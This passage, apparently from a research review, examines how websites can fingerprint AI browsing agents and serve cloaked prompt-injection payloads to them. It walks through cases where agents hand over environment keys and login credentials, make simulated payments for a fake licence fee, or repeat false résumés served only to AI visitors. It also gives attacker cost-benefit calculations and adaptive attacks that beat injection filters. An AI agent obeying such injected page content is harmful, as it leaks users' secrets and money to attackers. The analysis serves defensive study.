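They did test whether the classifier was recognising the software that runs the model. They served three open models with two different programs, vLLM and SGLang, then trained the classifier on sessions from one and tested it on sessions from the other. Macro-F1 stayed at about 83% to 84%, compared with 33% for guessing. When the classifier used only the agents' actions and ignored timing, macro-F1 was 70% to 73%. So the software alone doesn't explain the results. But they did not vary the graphics processors or the location of the servers, and a paid model's response time may change with the load on its vendor's machines.

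### Models that are not on the list

All the scores above come from closed-set tests. In the open-set tests, Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and measured AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen visit by the omitted model as less familiar than a randomly chosen visit by a known one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

Most models scored above 0.6, and the highest score was GPT-5.4's 0.84 on one of the Wikipedia task sets. Seed-2.0-Lite, the model behind the 96% headline figure, scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four task sets, so the classifier usually rated its visits at least as familiar as those of models it was trained to recognize. A model that is easy to identify when it is on the classifier's list can therefore be mistaken for one of the listed models when it is left out.

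An attacker's classifier is therefore least reliable just after a new model comes out. FP-Agent has the same limitation with new agent products, since it can only classify a visitor as one of the seven agents or a person.

### Asking questions instead of watching

A site could also try to make the agent reveal its model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a program that sends eight questions to a chatbot or similar application and uses the answers to pick the most likely model from 42 versions, with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker doesn't need to know the application's system prompt or settings.

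The skill lies in choosing the questions. A good question $q$ should get very different answers from different models, and similar answers from the same model in different applications. In simplified notation, the first aim is to make

$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\; d\big(M_v(q),\, M_{v'}(q)\big)$$

large, and the second is to make

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\; d\big(s(M_v(q)),\, s'(M_v(q))\big)$$

small. Here $M_v(q)$ is the answer of model version $v$, $s$ and $s'$ are two possible set-ups (a system prompt, the amount of randomness and so on), and $d$ measures how much two answers differ. The researchers started with about 50 promising questions and searched for a combination that worked well together.

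Asking a model for its name was unreliable. Only one of the models tested gave its exact version correctly, and several claimed to be ChatGPT or another company's product, probably because their developers had trained them on text written by other models. Harmful requests worked better, because each model tends to refuse in its own words regardless of its system prompt. Questions about the model's training data also worked better, because even an invented answer could be distinctive.

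LLMmap is more accurate than Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier, even though it has three times as many models to choose from. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the attacker in LLMmap can question the model and read its full replies, which a web page can't do directly. A page could include a question in its text, but the agent would have to follow that instruction, write an answer and send it back to the site. This would itself be an indirect prompt injection, used only to decide which injection to try next. It may fail, and a careful user or a filter could notice it, whereas passive recording carries neither risk.

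*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get text from an agent without a hidden instruction. The researchers built decoy services to attract AI agents that break into computer systems. One decoy releases fake credentials only after the agent has written a record explaining the change it wants to make. The researchers then compare short sequences of characters in that text with samples from known models. On two decoys, they identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. This figure includes runs in which the agent gave its model's name when the service demanded one, so writing style alone would presumably do worse.

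A decoy website can identify an agent's harness separately, with tests aimed at the harness's code. It can leave a request unanswered and time how long the harness waits before giving up, since each harness has its own limit. It can also send a fake password and see whether the agent later uses it in full, because some harnesses mask secrets before the model reads them. These tests identified the correct one of four harnesses in 92% of runs.

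These attacking agents work mostly through commands, so the percentages may not apply to agents that browse for a user, but the method probably would. Many ordinary forms ask for a message to the seller or a reason for returning a product, and an agent that fills one in gives the site a sample of its model's writing. The researchers tested their writing-style classifiers on harnesses or kinds of task missing from the training data, which suggests that style depends less on the harness than clicks and timing do.

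### What a fingerprint refers to, and how long it lasts

In most of these studies, an agent's "fingerprint" describes how one version of a model, in one harness and one browser set-up, carries out a particular kind of task on a particular site. A product's name covers many such combinations. In Fayolle and colleagues' recordings, the cloud version of Browser Use usually connected through home networks. In stealth mode, the same product used only three networks, and the reputation service listed 98% of its addresses as hosting, so a rule based on either pattern would miss the other.

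Some parts of a fingerprint also go out of date faster than others. During four weeks of testing in early 2026, Browser Use reported ten different versions of Chrome or Chromium, while ChatGPT Agent stayed on one, so in some products the exact browser version is a good clue for only a few weeks. A typing quirk lasts until a developer rewrites the code behind it. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria studied version 0.9.2 of Browser Use, and Fayolle and colleagues used versions 0.11.5 to 0.11.9, but neither group checked whether the quirks had persisted.

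Vendors can also change a cloud agent without telling anyone. ChatGPT Agent produced seven browser fingerprints during the FP-Agent study, and the most common accounted for only 64% of its visits. The study's classifier still recognised the agent because its training data included all the main variants. A classifier trained before the latest variant appeared might have failed. These studies don't show how long a fingerprint usually lasts.

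Models change quickly too. The list in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study ends with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the agents in *Say Shibboleth*, from the same year, already include Claude Sonnet 5. An attacker who relied on the older list would again face the open-set problem, because some agents would use models that aren't on it.

An attacker can afford to keep up with new models, at least for a narrow target. At about 55 cents per task, recording one paid model in one harness on 100 Wikipedia tasks would cost $55. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 300 Wikipedia tasks for training, but their classifier needed only about 100. Recording five models in four harnesses would cost about $1,100, and the attacker would pay again for each additional site and each full update. A system like the one in *Say Shibboleth*, which compares each visitor with stored samples, needs only a few recorded sessions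 to add a new model and doesn't have to be retrained.

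## What does knowing the exact agent add to an attack?

Recording several models in several harnesses costs money, so it should give an attacker something that a cheaper check for automation doesn't. Recognising a visitor can help in two ways. The server can hide the payload from everyone except its targets, and it can serve a payload written for a particular target. A check for automation is enough for most of the hiding, because it lets the server keep the payload away from people. To tailor a payload, the attacker needs to know about the specific agent when writing it, and the server sometimes needs to recognise that agent when it visits.

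### What cloaking conceals, and from whom

Text hidden by styling is still in the code that every visitor downloads, so a scanner that reads the code can find it. Cloaking removes this weakness by sending the text only to the agent. JFrog points out in *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* that the agent also cannot tell that other visitors received something different.

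The payload still has to reach the agent, so cloaking can't hide it from a filter that checks the text just before the model reads it.

Cloaking may also make an attack more likely to succeed. Text hidden by styling may never reach an agent that works from screenshots, but a server that sends a separate page to agents can put its payload in plain view or replace the whole page. However, in a browser such as Atlas or Comet, the user and the agent can share a page, and a user who is watching would also see the payload. Cloaking hides an attack best when the agent works in the background or on the provider's computers.

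### Zychlinski's experiment

Zychlinski tested the idea on a simple internal website with a page of API documentation, the instructions programmers follow to connect their software to a service. A script on the server classified each visitor as a person or an agent. People saw the documentation, while agents were told to authenticate first with the value of an environment variable, a setting on the user's machine that programmers often use to store secret keys. The page included the command that would display the value. Once the agent had sent the key, the site would then provide the real documentation, so the user got the expected answer and had no reason to look further.

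The visiting agent was Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn. Zychlinski reports that the attack succeeded in all cases.

The experiment shows that the attack can work from start to finish, but it is weak evidence of how often it would. Zychlinski doesn't give the number of trials. If each of the three models was tested once and all were equally vulnerable, a true success rate of 37% would still produce three successes about 5% of the time. He also doesn't report how the script recognised Cursor, how often it was wrong, or whether it had to handle visitors other than the researchers and their agent. Recognising agents is the hard part of cloaking on a public website, but it may have been trivial on an internal one.

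Cursor is also an unusual stand-in for a web agent. It could read the key because it works on a programmer's own files and can run commands there. A cloud agent that books flights has no such key to leak. The tests included no commercial browser agent, and all three models date from 2025.

The experiment also has no comparison in which every visitor received the same authentication demand. The model read only one version of the page, so it would presumably have handed over the key regardless of what people saw. Zychlinski measured whether three models would give a secret to a website that asked for it. He argued, but did not test, that cloaking would keep anyone else from noticing the request. That argument is sound as long as the server classifies its visitors correctly.

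### Serving false content by User-Agent

A second demonstration of cloaking used no hidden commands. For *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), the security company SPLX built a website for an invented designer. The site showed ordinary browsers a pleasant portfolio, but if a visitor's User-Agent string named an AI product, it served a profile describing her as a saboteur with a record of failed projects and ethical violations. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the false profile, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity warned that anything was wrong.

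SPLX then invented a job, a set of criteria and five candidates, each with an online résumé. For one candidate, Natalie Carter, the server gave AI visitors a version with grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When the researchers gave the same model downloaded copies of the résumés shown to human visitors, it scored her 26 and ranked her last.

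Besides the wording of one résumé, the two tests differed in format, since the model read web pages in one and local files in the other. The other four candidates received the same scores both times, which suggests that the format made little difference. Four identical scores are slightly odd, though, because the model's output can vary. SPLX doesn't say how many times it ran either test, or whether it ran both in one conversation, where the model could have reused its earlier scores. The 62-point difference is probably too large to be chance, but it comes from one staged example.

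There is also some doubt about what the server recognised. SPLX says only the User-Agent header decided which page a visitor received, and lists Atlas among the visitors it caught. But Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria point out that many browsing agents send generic User-Agent strings that look the same as those from a person's browser. SPLX mentions that Atlas read the résumés in its "retrieval mode". A likely explanation is that OpenAI's servers fetched the pages under one of the company's published names. If so, the demonstration applies to assistants that collect pages to answer a question, and less clearly to an agent that clicks through a site in the user's own browser.

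The attacker needed to know very little about the agent. SPLX's server checked for several product names but served them all the same false content, which would work on any model that treats web content as true. A recruiter who received Carter's inflated résumé might also have ranked her first, but because of the cloaking, anyone who checked her page would see only the modest version. The false résumé contained no instructions, so a filter that looks for them would have removed nothing.

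### A scam page refined against Comet

The best evidence for payloads fitted to a specific agent comes from *AgenticBlabbering*, a March 2026 study of Perplexity's Comet by the security company Guardio. Comet's agent acts through a browser extension on the user's machine, but the model that directs it runs on Perplexity's servers. Guardio used its own computer to record the traffic between the extension and the servers. The recordings contained far more than the chat panel displays, including the agent's screenshots, its commands, and its reasons for judging a page safe or suspicious.

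Guardio then used those reasons to improve a scam. In the scam, a user receives an invoice for something they don't remember buying and asks Comet to log in to a pet shop's website and submit a refund form. The researchers started with a deliberately bad fake login page. Each time Comet refused to continue, a second AI agent read its objections, rewrote the page to address them, and sent Comet back with the same request.

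Comet immediately rejected the first version as phishing. Its second warning was milder and cited generic details. On the third attempt, it read the page's text as well as the screenshot and flagged wording that pressured the user. On the fourth, it entered the user's login details and reported submitting a refund form that did not exist. The whole process took less than four minutes.

By Guardio's own description, an ordinary AI agent rewrites the page using written feedback, so an attacker would not need expertise in training models to build something similar. The method borrows from generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other, the idea of having one system produce candidates and another criticise them. The Hacker News (2026) instead describes the method as feeding the traffic into an actual generative adversarial network.

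Guardio concludes that once a scam gets past an agent, it will work on everyone who uses that agent. This is plausible because all Comet users depend on the same system. But Guardio tested one product with one story and one request, and reports a single successful run. It doesn't say whether the fourth page worked again, or when a user phrased the request differently.

Guardio also didn't try the finished page on any other agent. Most of the changes made it look more like a real shop, and a more convincing shop might fool other agents, or people, just as well. The study therefore shows that practising against a target helps an attacker, but not that the finished page works only on that target. Johnson and colleagues' computer-generated triggers are stronger evidence that payloads can be specific to a target, because they failed on two other models. But their method needs the model's weights,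 while Guardio's needs only a copy of the product.

An attacker can practise against Comet in private, then publish the finished page for everyone, without having to recognise Comet when it visits. The pet shop's server would not need to identify its visitors, because a person who opened the site would see a plausible login form. A fingerprint becomes useful if different agents need different pages, or if the attacker wants to hide the page from scanners.

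Some scams need no practice. In an earlier test, *Scamlexity*, Guardio sent AI browsers to a fake Walmart shop and a real phishing site imitating the bank Wells Fargo. It found that safeguards were missing or inconsistent, even though criminals had written the phishing site for people.

### One fraudulent page, 26 models

The same page can succeed on some models and fail on others, so knowing the model could help an attacker. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a 2026 report by another security company, examines a real fraud aimed at programmers and their AI assistants. The attacker's pages pose as documentation for a Python library and are filled with keywords to raise their search ranking. Hidden text and data meant for search engines present a $3 licence fee as the routine way to fix an error. The site accepts cards or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency,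 and then generates a fake key.

To see whether agents would pay, Zscaler built its own agent with tools for browsing and making payments, and ran it on 26 models. The payments were simulated. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That is 15% of the models, but the chance of success against a visitor depends on which models visiting agents run. If most ran Gemini 3 Flash, the page could succeed far more often, and if none ran any of the four models, it might never succeed. Zscaler doesn't say how often it tested each model, so a model that refused might have paid on another attempt. To find the greatest possible exposure, Zscaler also gave the agent no spending limit and a prompt that told it to operate independently. An agent that had to ask its user before paying would be a harder target.

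An attacker who could recognise those four models could show the page only to them and avoid 22 likely failures. But the list applies only to that page. Zscaler also tested a fake site imitating DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, by asking models which web addresses they trusted. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake, and neither had paid the false licence fee. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attacker has to test each payload on each model rather than rely on a general list of vulnerable ones.

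The DeBank results also depended on what else the model had read. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages that did not include the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. When Zscaler supplied the official site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. An attacker can't learn from a fingerprint which pages an agent has already opened, and in this test those pages mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

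### One page, six products

An attacker doesn't need to identify the product if the same page works on every product. LayerX, a browser security company, reported such a page in 2026. It contains a puzzle, based on the video game *BioShock*, that treats wrong answers to simple sums as correct. Once the agent has learned to play along, the last step is to open a private code repository where the user is logged in, copy login credentials and hand them over.

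LayerX tried the game on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. All six gave away the credentials. LayerX believes that an agent that has accepted the rules of a game stops applying the rules it follows elsewhere. If that is right, the attack exploits something common to current models, and changing the harness or the vendor would make little difference.

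LayerX ran its test in a controlled set-up with a file it had made itself. It doesn't report how many times it ran each product, or how many versions of the puzzle it tried before one worked on all six. The attack also requires the user to ask the agent to play. The attacker didn't need to know which product the victim used, but still had to know where the victim kept something worth stealing. In the demonstration, the game directed the agent to the repository of the victim's employer.

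Even so, six successes on products from six vendors are strong evidence that attackers often don't need to know the exact agent. This agrees with the WAAA study, where each of 14 attacks worked on four major models. Guardio's results don't contradict this, because Comet had learned to spot phishing pages and the attacker had to work around that particular defence. None of the six products had an effective defence against the game.

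The advantage of a universal payload may not last. LayerX told the vendors about the flaw between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas, Anthropic issued a patch that failed, Perplexity closed the report, and the other three companies did not reply. After the Atlas fix, an attacker who wanted to use the game would have had a reason to find out whether a visitor was Atlas. Knowing the exact agent becomes more valuable as vendors fix different flaws at different times, because a payload that once worked everywhere then works only on some products and versions.

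### When is a fitted payload worth the trouble?

An attacker's choice between a generic payload and one fitted to a specific agent depends on how common that agent is, how reliably the server recognises it, and how much better the fitted payload works. The following numbers are invented because none of these studies measured a generic and a fitted payload against the same agents.

Suppose a site receives 100 visits from agents, 40 of them from product A. A generic payload succeeds on 5% of visits by A and 10% of visits by the others. If the site shows it to every agent, it succeeds $40 \times 0.05 + 60 \times 0.10 = 8$ times.

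The attacker then develops a payload fitted to A, which succeeds 50% of the time when A is shown it. The server recognises 90% of A's visits, so it shows the fitted payload 36 times and succeeds 18 times. An attacker can also use both payloads, serving the fitted one to visitors recognised as A and the generic one to everyone else.

| Strategy | Visits that receive a payload | Successes | Payloads shown per success |
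|---|---|---|---|
| Generic payload for every agent | 100 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Fitted payload for recognised visits by A | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| Fitted payload for recognised visits by A, generic for the rest | 100 | 24.2 | 4.1 |

For an attacker who has to choose between the first two strategies, the fitted payload is better when its success rate $s$ satisfies

$$s > \frac{a\,g_A + (1-a)\,g_O}{a\,q}$$

where $a$ is the share of agent visits that come from A, $q$ is the share of those visits that the server recognises, and $g_A$ and $g_O$ are the generic payload's success rates on A and on the other agents. Here the break-even rate is $8/36$, or about 22%.

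If the fitted payload succeeds half the time, the server needs to recognise only 40% of the visits by A to match the generic payload's eight successes. Existing classifiers usually do better than that on sites they were trained on, but they may need to observe so much activity that they identify the agent only after it has left the page where the payload would have worked.

A product's share of visits matters more. If only 10 of the 100 visits came from A, the generic payload would succeed 9.5 times, but the server would recognise A only nine times, so even a fitted payload that never failed would do worse. A fitted payload would also do worse if the generic payload were very good. If something like LayerX's game succeeded on 60 of the 100 visits, a payload limited to recognised visits by A could succeed on at most 36. An attacker who aims at one product therefore needs that product to be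 popular or the generic payload to be poor.

The combined strategy is much easier to justify because the attacker gives up nothing on the other agents. If the server never mistook another agent for A, the fitted payload would only have to beat the generic payload's 5% on A. If it mistook 5% of the other agents for A, and the fitted payload always failed on them, the break-even rate would rise only to about 6%. The attacker must still develop the payload and collect the fingerprints. Judging by Guardio's four minutes, developing the payload may take little time, and collecting the fingerprints may cost tens of dollars for one model on one site.

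Failures can also hurt the attacker, because a refused payload may prompt the agent to warn its user or give the vendor a sample to study. In the example, the generic payload fails 92 times and the fitted one 18 times. If each failure loses the attacker a twentieth of what a success gains, the fitted payload breaks even at about 14% instead of 22%. Knowing the exact agent is therefore most useful to an attacker who wants to keep a method secret for a long time, and least useful to one who puts up cheap pages and abandons them.

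An attacker who doesn't know the exact agent can also put several payloads on one page. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a real page with 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI system approve a fraudulent advertisement for glasses. The attacker had numbered the methods in the page's code. Some hid the text from people and others disguised it from filters, so the attacker didn't need to know which method would get through. The drawback is that each added attempt gives a scanner another chance to detect an injection.

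### Has anyone cloaked a page against agents in a real attack?

There appears to be no public report of criminals serving one page to people and a malicious one to web agents. The demonstrations by Zychlinski and SPLX were staged, and Zychlinski lists how widespread such cloaking is on the real web as a question for future research.

Most real attacks described by security companies hide their payloads in simpler ways, or don't hide them at all. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of the injected prompts were in plain, visible text. Just under a fifth were in HTML attributes, the settings attached to a page's elements, which people don't normally see. Unit 42 calls this "attribute cloaking", but the server sends the same code to everyone. Attackers hid another 16.9% with styling that stops the browser from displaying the text.

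The advertisement for glasses came closer to real cloaking. One of its scripts waited before adding the hidden text to the page, so a scanner that looked only at the first moments would miss it. The delay separates visitors by how long they stay, without identifying what they are. The page also shows that real attackers already tailor payloads to a job, in this case reviewing advertisements, without knowing which company's product does it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an advertising checker in actual use.

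The payment fraud Zscaler reported showed no sign of cloaking either. The attacker hid some text with styling, but a person using an ordinary browser saw the same demand for a card or cryptocurrency payment as an agent did. Zscaler linked the fraud to ten code repositories, each leading to a similar website. One of those websites also appears in Unit 42's list from March, so the operation had probably been running for months without needing to separate agents from people. The cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the page demanded, and Zscaler thinks those payments may have come from earlier frauds.

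Websites already use cloaking for purposes other than phishing. Kang and colleagues note that some serve misleading content to bots they detect, to protect their material from copying. A criminal could do the same to agents with mostly existing techniques.

The absence of reports is weaker evidence than it may seem, because scans of archived pages, such as Google's, can easily miss a cloaked page. Victims might not notice the attack either, especially if the agent finished the task they set.

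Crude cloaking would be fairly easy to expose because a visitor can fake its User-Agent string. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning traffic, has found attackers using the names of AI companies' crawlers while they search for passwords and keys. Their string for Anthropic's ClaudeBot matched the real one exactly. A server with a rule like SPLX's would send its payload to these impostors, and to any researcher who faked the string. A server that also checked network addresses, browser traits and typing would be much harder to catch. An investigator might have to send the actual product to the site, save what it received, and compare that with the page a person gets.

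## Which defences hold at which level of attacker knowledge?

A cloaked attack fails if the server doesn't recognise the agent, if an investigator finds the hidden page in time, or if the agent can't do anything harmful after reading it. Defences can target any of these points, and some depend much more than others on what the attacker knows. Here, an attacker with general knowledge serves every agent the same payload, while one with specific knowledge recognises a particular agent product and has practised attacking it. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence, and gets around it by rewriting the payload or retraining the detector that identifies agents.

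### Removing the signs of automation

The easiest defence is to stop the browser from sending signals that software controls it. Browser Use and Skyvern already omit headless Chrome from their headers, so developers can evidently remove this signal without breaking the agent. It is worth removing because a cautious attacker relies on signals that rarely appear in a person's browser.

However, the developer has to remove every such sign, because the attacker needs only one. An agent with clean headers may still give itself away by filling in a form instantly or connecting from a data centre. More thorough disguises can work, at least at first. *FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Iliou and others in which classifiers detected simple bots with 95% precision and 97% recall, but were right only 55% of the time about bots that changed their fingerprints.

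Removing general signs also leaves traits specific to the product in place. For example, Skyvern's headers looked the most like a person's, but its browser traits still identified it. A disguise that works against an attacker with general knowledge can therefore help an attacker who has studied the product.

### Why randomised traits can give an agent away

Zychlinski suggests that agents randomise their User-Agent strings, screen sizes and other traits to blend in with human visitors. He did not test this, but Venugopalan and colleagues measured how well a similar tactic works for sellers of fake web traffic.

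They built a test site and bought visits from 20 services that advertised realistic traffic. Each service received its own secret web address, so the researchers knew who had sent each visit. Between September and November 2023 they recorded 507,080 requests and had two commercial detectors judge them. DataDome missed 44.56% and BotD missed 52.93%, although their makers claim at least 99% accuracy. (The paper's abstract gives the two figures the wrong way round.)

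But the altered traits often contradicted each other. A real iPhone reports that its screen can track five fingers at once. Bots posing as iPhones reported other numbers because their operators had changed the device's name but not all the traits that go with it.

Real devices come in a limited number of configurations, so for each pair of related traits, the researchers counted how many different values of one appeared with each value of the other. Where the count was implausibly high, they found combinations that cannot exist and turned them into rules. They also wrote rules about changes over time, such as a browser keeping the same cookie while its computer gains two processor cores between requests.

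With rules about contradictions within a single request and changes over time, the share of requests that got past DataDome fell from 44.56% to 23.12%, and the share that got past BotD fell from 52.93% to 29.14%. The rules about contradictions accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The rules about changes over time, used alone, raised each detection rate by only about one percentage point.

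The rules also flagged 3.16% of 2,206 requests from students, perhaps because some students were experimenting with tools that fake the User-Agent string. A site owner who responds with a CAPTCHA can tolerate that rate, but for an attacker who fears exposure it is too high, because 9,900 human visits would put the payload in front of about 313 people. Such an attacker would keep only the rules that no real device can break.

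Privacy browsers alter their traits too, with mixed success. Brave changes the memory and number of processor cores it reports, but picks values that ordinary computers have, so it broke none of the rules about single requests. It broke some of the rules about changes over time, however, because it kept its cookies while the reported hardware changed. Every request from the Tor browser failed because the time zone it reported did not match the location of its network address.

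An agent therefore has to imitate a whole plausible machine for as long as the site can link its visits. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a bot that did this would defeat their rules, but they expect it to be difficult because so many traits are connected. An agent in its user's own browser already has consistent traits and would probably do best not to change them.

The study's data are three years old and come from bots that inflate advertising figures. But web agents have since made the same kind of mistake, as AutoGen did with its mismatched browser names.

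### Making products look alike

Vendors could also give several products the same fingerprint, which would make it harder for an attacker to target just one of them. ChatGPT Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome already share a fingerprint on a Mac, apparently by accident.

A shared fingerprint doesn't hide that the visitor is an agent. It may even make agents easier to spot, since an attacker would need to list only one fingerprint to catch all of the products. To hide which product is visiting, the products would also have to behave alike, because typing and scrolling distinguish even the three that share a fingerprint. Competing companies would have to agree on how an agent fills in a form and keep to that agreement through every update.

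### Delays and fixed procedures

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two ways of disguising the model behind a visit. Since timing was the best clue, they first inserted random pauses between actions. A classifier trained on visits without pauses became much less accurate as the pauses grew longer. After retraining on visits with them, it regained most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agent did, such as where it clicked and how often it followed links. The pauses also slow the agent down. If each lasts between zero and five seconds, a 40-step task takes about 100 seconds longer on average.

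They then prompted every model to follow the same procedure. For the Amazon shopping tasks, the agent had to run one short search, look at the results in the order shown, and check each product page against the user's requirements. It also had to avoid unnecessary return visits, take one action at a time, and stop once the best product was in the basket. The test used four open models in Browser Use, so random guessing among them would score about 0.25.

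| What the classifier trained on | Macro-F1, original instructions | Macro-F1, fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Fixed procedure | Not tested | 0.955 |
| An equal mix of both | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The classifier retrained on the fixed procedure did slightly better than the original. Perhaps the procedure made each model more consistent across tasks, so the remaining differences between models stood out. The mixed classifier would suit an attacker when only some visiting agents follow the procedure.

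Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a vendor who kept changing the procedure would force an attacker to collect more data. But new recordings cost little and retraining takes seconds, so an attacker who was making money could afford to keep up with even weekly changes.

The fixed procedure also works only if the model follows it. The researchers did not test a harness that enforces uniform behaviour, for example by releasing actions at fixed intervals and always clicking the centre of a button. This might eliminate some clues. But no person behaves this uniformly, so the server could identify the visitor as an agent with near certainty, even if it couldn't identify the model.

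### Crawlers that change their identity

Many phishing sites already hide from security companies, a practice called cloaking. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites a study that found cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to set up fake sites. It also cites a test of 23 security crawlers, which attackers could avoid because the crawlers' fingerprints and network addresses varied so little. Attackers can learn to recognise an auditor in the same way that they learn to recognise an agent.

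PhishParrot is a crawler that changes its identity to suit each site. It first makes a plain visit and notes the site's registration, certificate, code and responses. It then searches a database for similar sites and gives a language model records of five visits that reached a phishing page and five that received a decoy. The model suggests which browser, country and type of network the attacker is probably looking for, and the crawler returns with that identity.

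Nakano and colleagues ran it on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days in March 2025 and passed the resulting pages to three phishing detectors. The detectors were right 88.0% of the time on average, compared with 54.8% when the pages came from a standard crawler running headless Chrome in an American data centre. A crawler that picked a plausible human identity at random did little better, at 57.1%, because looking human was not enough when an attacker was targeting a particular kind of person.

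The size of the gain is hard to believe, though. About 47% of the addresses were phishing sites, so the standard crawler's result is close to chance. Detectors given that crawler's pages also wrongly flagged about half of the harmless sites. A decoy page might make a detector miss a phishing site, but it shouldn't make harmless sites look fraudulent, so something besides cloaking probably lowered the baseline. The correct labels also came from VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of about 90 security products, and cloaking may have fooled some of those.

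This method would be difficult to adapt to web agents at present. PhishParrot started with 624 successful visits and 1,223 failed ones to learn from, but no criminal sites that cloak against agents are publicly known. The crawler also changes only its headers and network connection, so it could pass for an agent on a site that checks only the User-Agent string, but not on one that also checks installed fonts or typing.

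### Fetching the same page twice

An auditor can detect cloaking without past examples by fetching a page as a person and as an agent, then comparing the results. Pages without cloaking also change between visits because they load new advertisements, prices and recommendations, so the auditor should fetch the page several times under each identity. Cloaking is likely if copies fetched under different identities differ much more than copies fetched under the same identity.

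Auditing a server with an agent should work well if the server attacks every agent, since any convincing agent will trigger the payload. If the server attacks only one product or model, the auditor needs to use that product or model. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that if a payload is tied to one model, other visitors would never see it, including auditors who use a different model.

The number of visits can grow quickly. Four harnesses and 14 models make 56 combinations. If the server shows the payload on only one matching visit in ten, an auditor needs 29 visits with the right combination for a 95% chance of seeing it:

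$$1 - 0.9^{29} \approx 0.95$$

Covering all 56 combinations would take 1,624 visits to a single site. Being this cautious also means the attacker gives up nine-tenths of the chances to attack.

The auditor may also have to browse for a while, because a server that identifies models by their behaviour has to observe many actions first and would not attack a crawler that loads a page and leaves. But to record those actions, the site must put a script on the page, and the auditor can save it. *CrawlPhish*, a study of cloaking on phishing sites, similarly relies on the fact that a crawler can easily collect code that runs in the visitor's browser, but not code that stays on the server. The script may reveal only that the site records typing, which many legitimate sites also do.

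Some methods do not need to imitate the target. *PhishLumos* (2025) treats evasion as a warning sign and investigates a whole phishing campaign starting from a single address. If an attacker reuses the same hosting or certificates across many sites, a mistake on one site can expose the rest, even if no auditor sees a payload.

Zychlinski proposes honeypot agents that raise an alarm when a site tries to obtain data it shouldn't have. If the honeypot is a real copy of the product carrying fake secrets, much of its fingerprint will match the product's, and the investigator doesn't have to compare pages. But he did not build one, and a honeypot in a data centre would still look different from the same product on a user's laptop.

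*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2022) describes a defence against phishing sites that use cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to visitors that look like security scanners. The defence makes the intended victim look like a scanner, so the site shows them the harmless page. An agent could try the same thing. If attackers responded by serving the payload to apparent scanners, real scanners would find it. However, some honest sites might turn the agent away.

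### Filters and training against an adaptive attacker

If the payload reaches the agent, the outcome depends partly on how the developer trained and instructed the model, and on any filter that checks the text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences of these kinds. Most target prompt injection, while a few target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules.

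The automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes several payloads, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. One version uses a language model to rewrite the payloads, and another also trains the model that writes them, rewarding it when a payload succeeds. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online competition.

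| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to look for injections | Above 90% |
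| PIGuard | Uses a similar classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Attacks from a benchmark's fixed list had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A low success rate for attacks that the developer could have seen in advance is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

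The results for MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent normally, then again with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, something it read probably caused that action. Without knowledge of MELON, the search for attack payloads succeeded 76% of the time, because some of the payloads it found happened to work only in the normal run. With full knowledge, it targeted payloads of that kind and succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the defence secret would have stopped 19 attacks in 100.

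These rates don't apply directly to web agents. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search received the filters' confidence scores after each attempt, which a customer of a commercial browser would not normally see. Many tests also took place in simulated workplaces with calendars and chat channels instead of on live websites. But attackers may not need such good feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, human competitors with only limited information together broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%.

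Human attackers therefore belong in a serious test. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined Gray Swan AI, a security company, in a large public competition on indirect prompt injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

Filters are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider them useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and scans of the open web have so far found few attacks of any other kind.

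### What developers report about their own models

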